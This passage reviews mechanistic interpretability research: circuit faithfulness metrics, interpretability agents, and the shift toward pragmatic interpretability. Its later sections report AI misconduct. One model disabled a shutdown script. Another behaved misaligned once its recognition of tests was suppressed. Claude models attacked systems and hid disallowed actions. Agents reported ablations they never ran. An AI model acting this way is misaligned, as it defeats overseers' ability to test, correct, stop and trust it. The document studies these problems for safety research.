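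It's less clear how much this kind of mismatch explains ACDC's errors on real language models. The original Greater-Than work used nearly the same ablation as ACDC, except that it patched paths instead of edges. The IOI procedure differed from ACDC's in more ways. If mismatched ablations were the main problem, ACDC should do clearly better on Greater-Than than on IOI, but its AUC was slightly lower. Two tasks are too few to settle this, but they suggest that matching the ablations would not remove most of the disagreement.

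### Choosing between two circuits

Even if a faithfulness score has no absolute meaning, it could still help pick the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They ran four search methods 30 times per task, with different prompts each time, and extracted circuits of equal size. They compared pairs of circuits from the same method.

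For each circuit, they measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit's answer matched the full model's or, for Greater-Than, was a valid year. A pair is misranked if the "worse" circuit, the one with the lower score on this second measure, has the better faithfulness score.

The table gives the results for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and an acronym task, all using resample ablation. The last column shows how much lower the worse circuit scored, on average, in the misranked pairs.

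| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Subnetwork Probing, on edges | 13.2% | 1.96 |

Faithfulness does carry information about the circuits' behaviour, because an unrelated score would misrank about half of the pairs, leaving ties aside. Most of the losses are also small. On three of the four tasks, each circuit gave 300 answers because the researchers ran every prompt with three sets of corrupted values. A loss of 0.87 points on those tasks is fewer than three answers, and a fresh sample of prompts could reverse many of these rankings.

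The researchers also scored the circuits with averages and zeros, which made 15,948 comparisons on these tasks. In 1,354 of them, the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, and in 144 of those the loss was at least five points.

Misranking also occurred without a search algorithm, when Geng and colleagues swapped some components of the known circuits for others. Among the altered Greater-Than circuits, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, where the average loss was 25.5 points. The second measure used resample ablation in both cases, so this is further evidence that different ablations test different things.

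Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs they would not get in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to work with those altered inputs. To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used to find the set and on new ones.

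The altered inputs can change the ranking, but the result of 96 out of 100 is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers could try up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and some sets restored 80% of the groups of connections they had defined. They also acknowledge that restored signals may give a circuit information it would not compute itself. For 60 pairs, however, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, which is stronger evidence.

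The study's main limitation is that its second measure is also an ablation test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their results therefore show that two reasonable measures of behaviour sometimes disagree, but not which circuit is closer to the mechanism.

### The model's mistakes

An average score is a poor measure of how well a circuit matches the model on prompts the model gets wrong. GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so a circuit can fail to reproduce nearly all of these errors and still look faithful. In September 2026, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reported agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. With averages as the replacement values, the hand-found circuit and those from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning matched between 97.3% and 99.5% of the right answers,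 but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the wrong ones. Because the test allowed only two names, the circuits gave the right answer on the errors they did not match.

Agreement may be lower on errors only because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. The researchers checked this by comparing errors with right answers that were equally close. On some multiple-choice science questions, the gap disappeared. For a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 80.0% on all right answers but only 46.7% on the close ones, lower than the 54.9% on errors. On IOI, however, a gap remained for every circuit and ablation they tested.

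They then searched for what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3%.

Part of the missing computation depends on the object that one person gives to the other. The researchers took the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced the information from the object word with information from "snack". In 107 of them, the circuit switched back to the right name. The object should not affect who receives it, but it sometimes changes which name GPT-2 Small chooses, and the original circuit leaves this influence out.

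The omission may be acceptable for Wang and colleagues' purpose, which was to explain how the model finds the right name, but it is a serious gap for anyone using the circuit to find out why the model failed. Changing what ACDC optimises helps only partly. Giving errors half of the total weight in the search raised average agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

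### Different prompts, different circuits

If a circuit is the model's one mechanism for a task, a second search with new prompts should find it again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, tested this with 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a random sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, and from a mixture. For each model and each of these five word selections, they ran ACDC on three new sets of prompts.

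Overlap here is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two together. For circuits from the same band, average overlap was 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.39 share about 56% of their edges. Overlap between circuits from different bands was only slightly lower, at 0.76 and 0.37.

The circuits looked somewhat specialised for rare or common words, but edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency band also helped on the others. When the researchers added such edges to those common to all bands, accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow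 one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference.

ACDC therefore seems to return one of many interchangeable sets of edges. Greedy search can cause this, as it does with the OR gate, where the search order decides which input survives. But it is not the only cause. The paper cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who enumerated every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions. They found that many circuits reproduced the network's output without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

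Gradient methods also have problems with repeatability. In other work that the paper cites, Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores vary greatly from input to input. EAP-IG, the best method on average in the original MIB comparison, also did poorly on the copying task. In models above 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. The researchers attribute this to picking edges by individual score, which can leave a disconnected set.

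Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found the opposite problem, that one faithful circuit can contain several mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with prompts that list the contents of several boxes and ask what is in one of them, then ran EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a union of these two, with only 2% of its edges in neither, but its high faithfulness did not reveal this.

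Even within a single task, a circuit found on one variant may not be faithful on another. Rai and colleagues tested this with variants of four tasks, made for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or asking about a later box. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit was faithful on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits was, and in 7 neither was. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

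These results are compatible with the Pythia results, because changing how common the words are alters a prompt much less than changing its structure. One-way transfer is also weak evidence for separate mechanisms, since the circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. Only the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions clearly suggest different mechanisms, and only if faithfulness is a reliable measure.

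Different edges alone are therefore poor evidence of different mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' data, median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so it did not distinguish the two groups. It was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that transferred in neither direction. A better test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues also suggest grouping prompts with similar edge scores before searching for a circuit in each group. This separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases, but elsewhere it was not consistently better than random grouping.

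### What researchers now ask of a circuit

These criticisms have led researchers to ask for several tests instead of a single score. CircuitKIT, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs, includes six, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe:

- **Patching:** the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries corrupted values.
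- **Ablation:** it still does so when zeros or averages replace everything outside it.
- **Stability:** a search on a new sample of prompts finds much the same components.
- **Robustness:** the patching score holds up when the prompts are reworded or corrupted in another way.
- **Baselines:** the circuit does better than random circuits of the same size, and than components chosen for their large weights.
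- **Generalization:** the circuit also works on a related task.

The tests can give very different results for the same circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a variant of EAP produced a circuit that scored 1.00 on patching and 0.22 on ablation. Another method, CD-T, scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation, but its fifteen highest-ranked components included none of the heads in the reference circuit, and twelve were MLPs, which the reference does not list. Seth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting overlap with known circuits alongside faithfulness.

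CircuitKIT's list does not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends separating them at several circuit sizes and reporting the number of prompts in each group. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe the ablation exactly and to report the worst case as well as the average. Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many published circuits fail strict tests of this kind.

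That paper also recommends repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But repeating the search takes a lot of compute. The paper's full set of ACDC searches took about 736 GPU-hours on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Seth and colleagues' comparison of six search methods on IOI used a single random seed.

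## The dispute over automating the rest of interpretability

ACDC automated the search for a circuit, but people still choose which behaviour to study and explain what the circuit's parts do. Some researchers want AI agents to do this work too. Others, now including Conmy, want more researchers to move from reverse-engineering whole networks to narrower safety problems.

### The case for agents

Conmy and colleagues argued in 2023 that interpretability may need automation to reach large models. Faster search methods have since made the remaining manual work more noticeable. To explain a circuit, a researcher has to guess what each component does, write prompts that would expose a wrong guess, and revise. One published circuit in LLaMA-7B, for tracking which object is in which box, has 64 attention heads to explain.

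Tan (2025) called the field "a dream problem" for research agents in a November talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nearly all the experiments run on a computer, the software tools already exist, and an agent can test many of its claims causally. For example, if an agent concludes that a head copies a name, it can ablate the head and check whether the name disappears from the answer. Tan added that general coding agents such as Claude Code will already look for a circuit when told to.

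Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is optimistic for a different reason. Much of the field believes that a network represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons because it has more concepts than neurons, an idea known as superposition. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts before studying a model. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were, even though the model's size and training data had not changed. Cammarata concludes that researchers can study neurons and their circuits directly, and run experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations.

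If this working hypothesis is right, agents could explain a model's own parts instead of an autoencoder's approximation of them, but they would still have to work out how those parts combine. The evidence also comes from models that outsiders can inspect. In the LessWrong forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to those labs' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

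### An agent that explains published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six circuits that people had already found and explained, including IOI, Greater-Than and the 64 heads in LLaMA-7B. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could patch activations, look up where a head attends, and project a layer's internal values onto the vocabulary to see which words they promote. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each explanation to one of the published ones.

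The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Its explanations often matched the published ones, though seldom perfectly. For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed set of experiments themselves and asked Claude to explain each component from the results in a single pass. This one-shot baseline did about as well, so letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

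Haklay and colleagues then argued that this kind of test can't show much about either system. When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it data, it listed the heads' layers, numbers and roles. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the paper. This wasn't obvious from the agent's behaviour, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, and still made mistakes.

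To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the real IOI results with randomly shuffled ones. Scores barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. A system that only repeated the paper from memory would have scored the same at every noise level, so the experimental results did affect the scores. Below 70%, Claude may have recovered the real pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the test can't distinguish the two.

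Guessing is harder to rule out than recall. Claude didn't appear to know the paper on the box-tracking circuit, but it could propose an algorithm much like the published one without running any experiments. Researchers have studied only a few such tasks in depth, and these are simple enough that a plausible guess is often close.

The published explanations can also be wrong. An earlier study labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label might still fit the head's role on IOI prompts better than its behaviour on general text. Either way, a judge that treats the label as correct will mark a careful description that differs from it as wrong.

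Comparing final answers also does not measure how a system reached them. For example, the agent tested whether one head's behaviour carried over from people to companies, which the one-shot baseline could not do, but this test did not count towards the agent's score.

### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues proposed a score that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They swap the weights that decide where each head looks (the query and key weights, or KQ), and separately the weights that decide what it writes (the value and output weights, or OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

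dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)],

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap.

The silhouette score, a standard measure, then rates a grouping of heads. For one head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is positive when the head is closer to its own group. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5.

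On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the published groups averaged 0.21 and random groups averaged −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the one-shot baseline's averaged −0.08. On the acronym task, the best run of each system scored 0.30, above the published groups' 0.16. On the box-tracking circuit, neither system scored above −0.08, while the published groups scored 0.17.

The score measures how well a system sorts the heads, and a system can sort them correctly while describing every group incorrectly. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also look interchangeable, whatever they do. The score's agreement with the published groups also varies. Its rank correlation with the share of heads assigned correctly was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept.

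### Circuits with a known answer

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers whose circuits they could derive from source code, to keep the agents from relying on memorised papers. Other researchers had compiled these transformers with Tracr, then retrained them to make their weights more like those of ordinary models. Because each component corresponds to a known program variable, Khan and colleagues could write down what all 163 components do.

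Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes Python code to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, making up to three attempts in all. It then labels the component with one of five roles, such as "aggregator" for one that combines information across positions, and describes what the component does. It must also identify the task the whole circuit performs. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, their grades agreed well with those of human raters.

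| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role labels are the least informative column. An agent that always chose "mapper" would score 44%, because that label is correct for 72 of the 163 components. Qwen got two thirds of the labels right but misdescribed three quarters of the tasks. Description quality is closer to what a researcher needs. A partly correct description earns 0.5, and even the best agents averaged only slightly above that, on circuits with about two components each.

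The hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed, and most failures came later. In a hand-graded sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half of its code runs crashed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis.

Validation also contributed less to the scores than one might expect. When Khan and colleagues removed it, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. They also ran Claude Code, without HyVE's fixed steps, on 31 of the tasks. It identified as many tasks correctly as HyVE did with the same model, but it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model being studied and inferred the task from the sample inputs and outputs. Using new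 circuits therefore stops an agent from relying on memorised papers, but it can still often guess a simple task from a few examples.

Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit from an ordinary model, made up of ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. For GPT-5.4, they judged six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, which had the best task and description scores on the small transformers, got seven of the ten wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activations correlated with it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but mistaking correlation for causation is a serious error for an interpretability agent, because causal tests exist to catch it.

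All these models now have successors, so the scores probably understate what agents can do. Better coding models should write code that crashes less often, but it is less clear that they will design better experiments. Both studies also gave the agent the behaviour and the circuit at the start, so neither tested whether an agent can choose what is worth explaining.

### Checking the agents' work

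Tan concluded that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. He described agents that reported ablation studies their code did not contain. One agent "validated" an IOI-style circuit without running an experiment. It only checked whether a component was on its own list.

Tan, Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman are building a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to review the first agent's plan, code and findings. It checks coherence (whether the code carries out the plan), reproducibility (whether another agent gets the same results) and generalizability (whether the findings help predict what happens in new cases). The first two checks should catch an invented ablation. Generalizability is harder to check, because human reviewers also disagree about what a finding should generalize to. Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to evaluate MechEvalAgent.

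Rerunning the code also can't fix a poor measure. If the faithfulness score depends on the type of ablation, two agents that use the same ablation will agree but may both be misled.

### Whether full reverse-engineering is the right goal

A different objection applies whether people or agents do the work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had shifted from complete reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The objection came from within the field. Earlier that year, Nanda and Conmy had co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many others, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team later made a similar change.

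The DeepMind team was disappointed with the results of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Some components, such as the backup name movers, compensate when others are ablated, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant error, which shows no sign of going away. Current models also reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, so the algorithm researchers need to recover is far more complicated than one for predicting a single next word.

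The team's other reason was that researchers easily fool themselves about progress. It spent much of 2024 making autoencoders more accurate without learning whether greater accuracy made them more useful. It now wants researchers to validate each project on a proxy task, a concrete test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. Much of the evidence for ACDC and its successors comes from GPT-2 Small, but the team does not recommend starting with models that small, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models.

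Its main example is a safety test that had stopped working. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They had computed the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without tracing a circuit. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and a clearer prompt fixed the problem.

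Nanda and colleagues would let ambitious work continue as "one bet among several", but they ask that it show its value on tasks like everything else. They would use attribution graphs as a standard tool wherever the software for them is already in place. They count agents' ability to carry out some investigations as a success, and they recommend teaching agents to do interpretability. So one can favour automation and still reject complete reverse-engineering as the main goal.

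Anthropic's team described its own shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned intentions they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Basic science of how models think and generalise remains on its agenda.

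Lindsey's reasons partly differ from DeepMind's. Claude models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These changes strengthen the case for looking inside models and weaken one part of the DeepMind team's case, since the shutdown investigation depended on reasoning that people could read. However, a monitor may only need to detect a bad intention, not fully explain the circuit behind it.

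### Replies from the ambitious side

Some readers of DeepMind's post objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, so requiring results within ten years would exclude those discoveries. Others answered that most progress comes from small, practical steps. Nanda and colleagues leave some room for curiosity, but they try to see within about two weeks whether a research direction is working.

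*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pragmatists judge interpretability against prompting and reading outputs on the same tasks, even though interpretability takes more resources. As a result, it says, the work that survives is whatever beat those baselines, whether or not it helped anyone understand how the model works.

The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced at Anthropic. One copy of a model turns an activation into a text description, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines in an automated test that requires investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But according to the post, nobody can trace which part of the activation led to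 a given sentence, and the tool's descriptions may include thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with independent methods.

The complaint is fair as a warning about which projects get support, but a proxy task can also test understanding. Nanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and another group had to find the goal without being told what it was. The same kind of test could show whether an ambitious method works.

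Many researchers still pursue the original aim. *Reverse engineering*, a page in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in the area. The page lists DeepMind's post among its critiques, and the researchers it names include Heimersheim, a co-author of ACDC, and Belinkov and Mueller, who worked with Haklay on the study of agents. Capable agents would save this group the hours that explanation takes, but they would not by themselves remove the obstacles that Nanda and colleagues list, since backup heads can make an ablation's results just as misleading when an agent runs it as when a person does.
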